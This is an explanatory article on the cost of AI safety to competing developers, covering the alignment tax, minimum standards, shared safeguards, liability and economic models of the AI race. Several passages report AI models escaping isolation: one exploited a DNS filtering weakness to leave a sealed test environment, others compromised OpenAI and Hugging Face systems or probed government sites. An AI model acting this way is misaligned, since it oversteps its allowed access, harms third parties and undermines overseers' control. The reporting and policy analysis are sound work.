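# Equalizing the cost of safety among competing AI developers: minimum standards, shared safeguards and liability

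## Why safety can cost a developer its place in the market, and three ways to remove that cost

Developers of advanced AI spend money, computing power and time on safety. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, screen users' requests, protect model files against theft, and sometimes delay a release until they have fixed a problem. A rival that skips this work can release sooner, charge less, or put the savings into a more capable model, so a careful developer may lose customers. Policy proposals try to remove that disadvantage in three ways. Governments can hold every developer to a minimum safety standard, someone can build safety tools and give them to all developers free, and courts and legislatures can make developers pay for the harm their systems cause.

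### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term alignment tax, or safety tax, for the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a safe AI system instead of an otherwise equal unsafe one. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue.) In their entry on the term for the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, markovial and Dakara also count developers' time and computing power, and describe two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. At the maximum, making the system safe destroys all of its performance, so the developer must choose between an unsafe system and no system. The two writers expect real cases to fall in between. One recent example is OpenAI's new monitoring, whose overhead Constantin (2026) put at about 20% of computing power in *OpenAI is rewriting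 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea of an alignment tax its usual form in a talk in August 2019. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* quotes him describing it as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", though its etymology points to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk. In Christiano's view, developers can be willing to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it by finding methods that make the safe version nearly as cheap and capable as the unsafe one. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* divides paying into persuading individual developers to bear the cost and arranging coordination that lets a whole group bear it. Proposals to equalize costs take the second approach, since a company that would pay if its rivals did may well refuse to pay alone.

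### The cost of safety and the competitive penalty

Suppose two developers sell similar models, and answering a million requests costs each of them $1,000 in computing. Monitoring those requests for misuse adds 20%, or $200. If only one developer monitors, it spends $200 more than its rival and must either charge more or earn less. If both monitor, their costs are equal and neither can undercut the other.

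A developer that monitors pays an alignment tax of $200 whether or not its rival monitors too. The competitive penalty of safety is what a developer loses relative to its rivals because it takes safety measures that they do not take. This penalty falls from $200 to nothing once the rival also monitors. Similarly, a developer that delays release for three months of testing loses its lead if its rivals skip the testing, but keeps it if they all wait.

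So a policy can leave the whole tax in place and still remove a developer's main commercial reason for avoiding it. Customers or shareholders still pay the $200. Whether developers would take more care once the penalty was gone is a separate question, which economists study with formal models of the race.

The same rule can also burden some companies far more than others. A developer's burden is its yearly safety cost as a share of its revenue. A fixed cost, such as building a set of tests for dangerous abilities, is about the same whatever the developer's size. A running cost, such as screening every request, grows with use or sales. If a test suite costs $20 million a year, the burden is 0.1% for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $200 million. If monitoring instead costs 20% of what each company spends on computing, and both spend half of their revenue on computing,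 the burden is 10% for each. A rule made up mostly of fixed costs can therefore protect a large, careful developer from careless rivals of its own size while placing a burden a hundred times greater on a small one.

### Who bears the harm

Even a developer with no rivals might take too little care, because it pays for all of its precautions while much of the harm they prevent would fall on other people. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality. For example, a precaution that costs $10 million a year and removes a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of a $3 billion accident prevents an average of $30 million of harm a year. If the developer would suffer only a fifth of that harm, the precaution saves it an average of $6 million a year, so a developer that considers only its own finances will not take it. Society as a whole then loses a net $20 million a year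 on average.

A smaller incident of this kind happened in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company ran its models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, along with systems belonging to Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI set up the tests. OpenAI had some reason of its own to prevent this because it bore part of the damage, but it did not bear all of it.

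Rivalry makes the shortfall worse, because a developer that skips the $10 million precaution can spend the money on performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) argues that developers who do not carry the full risk of their systems may shift spending from safety to performance to raise their chance of being first. The externality and the competitive penalty are still separate problems, and a policy can fix one without fixing the other. If two developers both skip the precaution, neither faces a competitive penalty, but the public still carries most of the risk.

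### What developers do about the penalty

Developers have allowed for this competitive disadvantage in their own safety policies, the voluntary documents in which a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and which safeguards it will then apply. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its four conditions, it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The third condition is the weakest, because a second dangerous system adds less risk than the first and a company under pressure has reason to judge the added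 risk small. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, but in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it still classified its newest model under the existing version.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if necessary. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and readers took this as a promise to pause. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces how the exceptions had already widened. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.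 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's fuller reasoning. If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead over every competitor. It also commits to delay if there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case it will at least match them. In both cases, Anthropic would lose little or no ground by delaying. It says it would strongly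 consider pausing in other situations but doesn't promise to.

Competition explains only part of this change. Williams and Freund report a second motive: under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher danger level triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. They also note that the company kept all of its existing safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic always flagged in earlier versions that key commitments might be dropped if rivals made no similar ones. One critic replied in the comments that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Either way, the commitment depended on what rivals did, and the dispute is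 over whether Anthropic was candid about that.

A company that blames its rivals when it loosens its safeguards may have other reasons, so such explanations deserve some suspicion. But employees also report competitive pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signers describe each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

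Later that year, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, so the competitive penalty does not always stop a developer from slowing down. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that the shift toward safety would have a cost and would be worth it (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). But OpenAI also said the pause had a competitive cost (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026), argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and asked for shared rules. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026).

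Clauses in safety policies that refer to rivals create a further danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the policies of twelve companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken collectively over time. If each company may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless release can lead all of them to do so.

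### The race to the top

Some people expect competition to raise safety without help from policy. Anthropic has popularized the phrase "race to the top" for the idea that when a leading developer shows it can be careful and still succeed, safety becomes a selling point and rivals have to follow. This does happen where failures hurt the buyer. Customers complain about unreliable models, and developers hurry to fix them. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are safe as well as capable. In such a market, the safety tax can be close to zero or negative.

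Competition may have helped safety policies spread among AI developers, but the spread was slow and competition was not the only cause. Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, a long time in an industry that replaces its best models several times a year. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had also promised to publish such policies, and four more joined them later.

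The contents of these policies have spread less than their format. METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in seven, including Anthropic's. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%, but a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%. These scores measure written commitments, and companies may do more than they write down. Still, if developers were racing to match one another's best safeguards, the gap between 18% and 54% should be much smaller.

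In the spirit of the race to the top, Anthropic's current policy commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard, but only if it can do so at comparable or lower cost. This kind of competition does little to spread safeguards that are expensive to copy and protect outsiders more than customers.

### Three instruments

A minimum standard is a legally binding level of safety effort or performance that every covered developer must meet. A developer that already meets it pays little more than the cost of proving compliance, while a rival below it must spend more to catch up. The standard therefore removes the competitive disadvantage of doing the safety work it requires, but not of doing more. Because fixed costs burden small companies most, lawmakers usually apply the rule only above a threshold of training compute, revenue or capability. Anthropic, which favors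 outside governance of all the leading developers, also asks regulators to spare smaller ones unnecessary compliance work. California, New York and the European Union already have laws that draw on the companies' own safety policies. Enforcement matters as much as the text of the rule, because a rival that evades the standard puts developers that obey it at a disadvantage again.

With shared safeguards, one organization, such as a government, a charity or a rival company, pays the fixed cost of building a tool that all developers can use. The tool may be a guard model (a separate and usually smaller model that screens another model's inputs or outputs for harmful content), an evaluation framework (software for running and scoring tests on AI models) or a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule). Small developers gain the most, because building these tools alone would be hardest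 for them. Each developer still pays for the computing that a guard model uses on every request. Nobody has to use the tool, so a careless rival can still avoid that cost.

Liability moves the cost of harm from the victims to the developer. In the earlier example, a developer that must pay for all the damage it causes loses an average of $30 million a year if it skips the $10 million precaution. The same is true of its rivals, so none of them can gain a commercial advantage by being careless. Strict liability makes a developer pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Both depend on the developer's ability to pay. A company worth $500 million cannot cover a $3 billion accident, which makes it what lawyers call judgment-proof. If the chance of such an accident is one in a hundred each year,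 the company stands to lose only $5 million a year on average, and skipping the precaution is profitable again.

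## Adding up what safety costs each developer

A company's books show only part of what safety costs it. They include salaries and audit fees, but not what the company loses when safety work lowers a model's scores or delays its release. That loss may be larger than all the recorded costs combined.

A developer's cost account compares its year with the year it would have had selling an otherwise equal model with no safety work. The account lists every item on which the two years differ and marks each as a fixed or running cost. It spreads one-off spending over the years in which it is useful, so a $30 million test suite that lasts three years counts as $10 million a year. The burden is the total divided by revenue.

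| Item | What to count | Fixed or running |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Safety teams, and the product work they would otherwise do | Mostly fixed |
| Testing | Building tests for dangerous abilities and running them on each new model | Mostly fixed |
| Screening | Building a guard model, then the computing it uses on every request | Fixed to build, running to use |
| Security | Protecting model files and isolating test environments | Mostly fixed |
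| Audits | Fees, and staff time spent supplying evidence | Mostly fixed |
| Paperwork | Safety policies, risk reports, incident reports and records | Mostly fixed |
| Lost capability | Sales lost because the safer model does some things worse | Running |
| Refused business | Requests and customers that the developer turns away | Running |
| Delay | Postponed or lost sales, idle computers, abandoned training runs | Grows with the sales at stake |

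The comparison leaves out costs that the developer would pay anyway. An AI company has its own reasons to guard its model files against theft, so the comparison counts only the cost of the extra security needed for safety.

The total also includes the value of what the developer gives up without spending more money. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the newspaper Beijing Business Today, reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after three incidents in which its models got out of test environments. Anthropic would have paid those engineers either way, but it lost their product work. If each engineer would have brought in $1 million a year (an assumed figure), the move cost Anthropic about $150 million a year.

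Computing power needs the same treatment when it is scarce. In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of capacity, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A company in that position has to take computing for safety monitoring from paying customers, because it can't simply buy more. In the earlier example, monitoring a million requests took $200 of computing on top of $1,000. If a million requests sell for $2,000 and there is no spare capacity, the computing used for monitoring could have served another 200,000 requests, so the developer loses $400 in sales.

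A developer can lose business by refusing single requests, as when a guard model wrongly blocks a chemistry student's question, or by turning away whole groups of customers. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The revenue lost from customers who would have paid for Mythos but could not get it counts toward Anthropic's safety costs for that year.

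### What the law adds

In the explanatory memorandum to its April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission estimated what suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, would spend on compliance. For an average system worth about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's price. The estimate is little help for the largest AI developers, because EU lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models later, and those models cost far more than €170,000 to build.

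It is easier to say what work the laws require of these developers than what that work costs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, compares six US state bills with the EU's code of practice and two voluntary frameworks. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce the risks of their models. Nearly all also include security measures, and many include incident reports.

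The bills that became law mostly require what large developers already do, so those developers mainly pay for extra paperwork, while a company starting from nothing pays for a whole safety programme. An official estimate that averaged the two costs would be too high for large developers and too low for companies building a programme from scratch.

Differences between the laws also add some cost. CSIS found that developers generally have to keep compliance records for a model's lifetime plus five years, but for ten years under the EU's Act. California usually allows 15 days to report an incident and New York 72 hours, and both shorten this to 24 hours when someone's life is in immediate danger. The EU's code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code also covers risks that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation, and developers have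 to build separate tests for them. Illinois requires an outside evaluation, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they had one.

Even light duties cost smaller developers a larger share of their revenue. If keeping up with these duties takes 20 people at $400,000 each, the cost is $8 million a year, which is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 2% for one that earns $400 million.

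Safety documentation costs a developer more if training has to stop while it is written. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The model for this documentation is the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. Writing one may take only a small team, but if thousands of chips sit idle until the team finishes, the delay accounts for most of the cost.

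### Capability lost to safety training

Researchers usually measure lost capability by testing a model before and after safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this loss, the "safety tax", for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The tax is J₀ − J₁, where J₀ is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J₁ is its score afterwards, or zero if the score does not fall. A model that drops from 80% to 76% has a safety tax of four percentage points.

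This definition leaves open whether a tax exists. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The experiments so far fall between these positions. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues first trained models to reason, which made them less safe, and then gave them safety training. The second step restored safety but significantly lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. The researchers tried two sets of safety examples, SafeChain, in which the model reasons its way to a safe answer, and DirectRefusal, in which it refuses. DirectRefusal made the models safer than SafeChain did but also lowered their accuracy more.

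Other researchers have since reduced the loss. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one team froze the parameters that matter most for reasoning and trained the rest for safety, while others built safety examples from a reasoning model's own output. The survey found that such methods reduce the loss but still leave a small one.

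These experiments add brief safety training to a finished model. Large developers can mix safety training into a much longer training process and adjust it until the scores recover, so their loss may well be smaller. A developer's own scores on the same tests before and after safety training are a much better measure than a figure from a paper, which also goes out of date as methods improve.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has published a comparison of this kind for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it sells. The model was released in October 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. In the company's tests of how well the model could exploit real software flaws, a version trained with this material completed 90.5% of the tasks and the released version completed 81%, as Constantin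 reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

The cuts therefore lowered the model's score by 9.5 points and doubled the share of tasks it failed. They also put Kimi behind DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. Kimi trails it by 4.7 points, but would have led by 4.8 without the cuts. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3, which solved 33.3% of the tasks. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement over K3 that it could have had.

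Whether this loss hurt Moonshot commercially is less clear. Security firms pay for a model that finds flaws, but most customers want other things. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Moonshot's launch post. We would also need the coding score of the version without the cuts, since removing material on hacking could weaken ordinary programming too. Moonshot deliberately made its model worse at hacking because that ability was dangerous, unlike the unwanted loss of reasoning in Huang and colleagues' models.

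To include a loss like this in the total, someone has to convert points into money. One method is to estimate how much of the developer's revenue depends on the weakened ability, and how much of that would go to a rival with a better score. Another is to convert points into time first. If the best scores on a test rise by ten points a year, a two-point loss puts a developer about ten weeks behind. Someone must still estimate how much that delay would cost the developer.

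### Delay

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* attributes the pause to a research model that exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to Beijing Business Today, the model was working on an information-retrieval task in a sealed test environment. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it got out through a weakness in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and contacted a public chatbot. An automatic monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes.

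ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers kept running, so the pause cost the company no immediate sales. But a company that spends $5 billion a year on computers for training loses about $150 million if they stand idle for eleven days, unless it uses them for something else. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI shifted resources to safety during an earlier pause, in August, which would have put some of the computers to use. OpenAI also decided to start a new training run instead of resuming the one in which the incident happened, so the total should include the cost of whatever part of the old run it could not reuse.

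The largest loss may come later, if the next model reaches customers late. At almost the same time, on 28 September, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). A developer in that position should budget for delay every year as a regular expense.

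Estimating the cost of a delay requires knowing when the product would otherwise have been released. Nobody knows when GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out if OpenAI had ignored its researchers' concerns, or whether some ordinary fault would have delayed it anyway. The extra time may also have improved the product, since customers dislike agents that exceed their instructions, and that gain should be subtracted from the cost. A delay also costs a company less if its rivals wait too, as they would in a joint pause, an idea Altman raised at a staff meeting in September. An eleven-day delay could therefore cost little or be ruinous, and OpenAI could not tell which from its own accounts.

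### Three developers compared

An invented example shows how these costs fall on companies of different sizes. Developers A and B each have revenue of $20 billion a year, and developer C has $0.4 billion. A full safety programme has a fixed cost of $100 million a year: $40 million for building tests, $20 million for building a guard model and $40 million for staff and audits. It also has a running cost of 2% of revenue, mostly for screening requests. This example leaves out lost capability, refused business and delay for now.

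At first only A runs the programme. It pays $100 million plus 2% of $20 billion, or $500 million in all, a burden of 2.5%. B and C pay nothing, and B can spend $500 million more than A on performance or lower prices. If a law then required the full programme of all three, the costs would look like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $20 billion | $0.4 billion |
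| Fixed cost | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Running cost | $400 million | $400 million | $8 million |
| Total | $500 million | $500 million | $108 million |
| Burden | 2.5% | 2.5% | 27% |

The law completely removes A's disadvantage against B. But C now carries almost eleven times A's burden, even though all three have the same duties and C pays the least in dollars. The fixed cost accounts for the whole difference in burden.

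A developer's burden is the fixed cost divided by its revenue, plus the running rate. With these numbers, a company needs about $3.3 billion in revenue to bring its burden down to 5%, and $1.25 billion for 10%. Lowering the running rate would reduce all three developers' burdens by the same share of revenue, while lowering the fixed cost would help C far more than the others. If the fixed cost fell by half, A's burden would drop from 2.5% to 2.25% and C's from 27% to 14.5%.

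Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a young AI company can afford, because such companies often live on investors' money. If C spends $1 billion a year, most of it from investors, the programme takes 10.8% of its budget, compared with 27% of its revenue. The budget share is much less alarming, but still large. An account of a young company's safety costs should give both figures.

Delay can change the totals substantially. Suppose A's next model would bring in an extra $500 million a month in sales, half of which would go on the computing needed to serve customers. Each month of delay then costs A $250 million, so a two-month delay costs as much as a year of the safety programme. If customers worth 5% of A's revenue also move to B for good during the delay, A loses another $1 billion in sales every year. A rule that made B wait as well would prevent most of the loss from customers switching,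 but A would still pay for the programme and the two-month delay.

If the developers are racing for a single large prize, the sums grow further. In the model used by Jensen and colleagues, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of the competitors' total performance. Leaving C aside, if A and B start level, each has a 50% chance. If safety work or delay lowers A's performance by 10%, its chance falls to 0.9 divided by 1.9, or about 47.4%. With a prize of $100 billion, that drop costs A $2.6 billion on average, more than five times the cost of its yearly safety programme. With a prize of $10 billion, it costs $260 million, about half the cost of the programme. The result depends almost entirely on the size of the prize, which nobody can measure, so a cost account should show delay as a range, separately from the costs that developers are billed for.

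## Checking whether equal safety costs would make the race safer

In the example of the three developers, a law that requires all of them to run the full safety programme removes A's disadvantage against B, since both then pay $500 million a year. But the law doesn't change how much B can gain by getting ahead of A. If they are racing for a $100 billion prize, as in the earlier calculation, a 10% better model raises B's chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%, which is worth $2.4 billion to B on average.

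A different law could equalize the developers' pace, for instance by limiting the computing power each may use to build stronger models. B could then no longer buy the extra 10%. So policymakers have to decide whether to equalize the cost of safety or the gain from going faster. Economists have built several models of the race that bear on this choice, but the results differ because the models rest on different assumptions about where the risk comes from and how developers respond to one another.

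### A race among three developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tests both kinds of rule in one model. Three developers start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time in between the takeoff period. Each developer uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research. It chooses once, at the start, what share to use for research on more capable models, and it uses the rest to serve customers.

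Cutting a developer's research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so the slower developer has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

The risk of catastrophe in any month rises with the capability of the models and the speed at which they improve. It falls as safety researchers learn more. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the risk at every later stage by 64%. Going slower lets researchers learn more before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also means people spend more months living with models that are already risky. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the extra research is larger than the harm from the longer exposure.

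A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A developer that arrives a year before its two rivals, who arrive together, wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

### The price of a month's delay

Gan adds the monthly risks to get a cumulative hazard, H, and calculates the probability of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H). A risk of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

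A developer that delays by one more month loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because later money is worth less, and another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75%. When one developer slows down alone, the hazard falls by only a third as much as when all three do, so the developer will wait only if a month's delay by everyone would lower H by at least three times 2.75%, or about 0.083.

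Under a common rule, all three arrive later by the same amount and nobody's odds change. A month's delay then loses only the 0.25%, so the industry as a whole would accept it if it lowered H by 0.0025. A racing developer would accept the same delay only if it lowered H by 33 times as much.

In general, N racing developers slow down by a month only if doing so lowers H by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how strongly arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize. Under a common rule, the threshold is r. Safety spending appears in neither formula, so equalizing it or raising it for everyone does not change the reward for speed.

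Without a rule, the three developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the three as a group cuts that share to 0.06%. The takeoff period then lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 5.8%.

This gap of 69 percentage points arises because developers compete for the prize and because each ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. The contest's share of the gap depends on which of these two forces is removed first. If a lottery awarded the prize, so that speed earned nothing, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, and the contest would account for 91% of the gap. If each developer instead first took full account of the danger it creates, while still competing, the risk would fall to 33%. Ending the contest would then remove the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap. Gan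 averages the two orders and gets 65%, but no single figure is the right one because the forces multiply each other.

### A safety requirement compared with a speed limit

Gan also calculates the effect of requiring every developer to put 25% of its computing power into safety, five times the usual share. The table compares this with limits on capability research. The takeoff periods of 16, 28 and 33 months were calculated with Gan's formula for arrival dates.

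| Rule for all three developers | Share for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% of computing power for safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Research share of 10% | 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| Research share of 5% | 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| Best common pace for the developers jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The safety requirement reduces the risk, but the developers respond by speeding up, moving all of their remaining computing power into capability research. If they had kept the research share at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46% according to Gan's equations, so their response undoes roughly a quarter of the improvement.

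Most of the remaining risk comes from the time that safety research takes. Half of the learning in Gan's model happens without any dedicated computing power, and the other half grows only with the square root of the safety share. Five times the computing power therefore makes researchers learn only about 1.6 times as fast, and they still have just 16 months. If the developers follow the best common pace as well as the 25% requirement, the risk drops to 4.1%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the slower pace, which lowers the risk to 5.8% even with the usual safety share.

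The speed limit's apparently overwhelming advantage in these figures comes at a research share of 0.06%, which is close to a complete halt, and no government has proposed one. The safety requirement compares quite well with more moderate limits, lowering the risk about as much as cutting every developer's research share from 50% to 10%. Gan also considers common rules that may delay arrival by at most 12 months. The best of these leaves a risk of 47%, only about seven percentage points lower than the safety requirement does.

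The speedup is probably also too large in the model. A developer in the model earns nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so it can stop serving them without losing revenue. A real company that depends on subscriptions could not divert all the computing power it uses for customers to research.

The same reasoning applies to audits. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, such an agreement does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster, but it can lower the risk by improving safety work. If audits made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace. They would speed up in response, which would bring the risk back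 up to 66%. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

One careful developer reduces the risk less than a rule for everyone would. If only one of the three slows to the best common pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

In this model, the race would slow without limits on anyone's speed if every developer published its capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead and all of them would choose the slow common pace. In practice, developers would publish late and keep some work private, and their publications would inform foreign rivals. Sharing safety tools, by contrast, leaves each developer's capability findings private, so the contest continues.

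### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% in Gan's model are judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes them choose this. The model therefore can't show that competition would lead developers to put that much into capability research, only how strong the contest must be if they do.

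The gain is smaller when the starting risk is lower. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the best common pace reduces it to 3.8%, a gain of 21 points. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first, 20% if Gan removes it second, and 44% on average. Below a starting risk of about 12%, the calculation no longer works, because the developers would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest. The percentages are therefore of little use to people who think catastrophe is unlikely. In all of Gan's tables, competing developers go faster than they would jointly choose. This would not hold if safety researchers learned nothing as time passed, because delay would then bring no benefit and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

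Also, the common pace is best only for the developers. Gan's calculation leaves out what customers lose when better models arrive years later and what people outside the industry lose in a catastrophe.

### Developers that watch each other

In Gan's model, developers choose their speed only once, so none of them can respond when a rival breaks a promise to go slowly, and voluntary pledges fail. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops this assumption. Its two firms see each other's progress and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. The risk of catastrophe is zero while the better of the firms' two AI models stays within what safety research can handle, and it grows as that AI model gets further ahead of the research. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits.

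Whether such firms race depends on how the danger compares with the profit they give up by slowing down. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If both firms slow to the speed of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still lowers its profit at the full rate.

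Fudenberg and Koh compare the two thresholds with the "effective hazard", their measure of the danger that racing creates. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, firms that start level with safety research cannot keep to a safe pace, because either one gains by racing ahead. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead gains by holding back even against a rival that always races. Between 0.5 and 1, a safe pace and permanent racing are both stable, so two firms with the same costs and fears may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader whose rival always races earns 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing.

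Neither firm pays for safety in this model, so there are no safety costs to equalize. The firms can still choose whether to race. In the middle range, a government might only need to persuade each firm that the other will hold back, for example by setting a binding limit on speed.

Restraint is harder when firms can hide a new model until they deploy it, a case that Fudenberg and Koh also consider. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that cheats undetected for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then starts racing. In the middle range of danger, firms can keep to a safe pace only if cheating is detected soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let outside evaluators, such as METR, follow their internal progress. An audit that checks only how much a developer spends on safety would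 not reveal this kind of cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh differ from Gan on whether firms can see a rival accelerate and respond in time. Two large developers with outside evaluators on their premises might fit the situation Fudenberg and Koh describe. With many developers, some of them secretive or abroad, Gan's assumption seems more realistic.

### Equal restrictions that are equally weak

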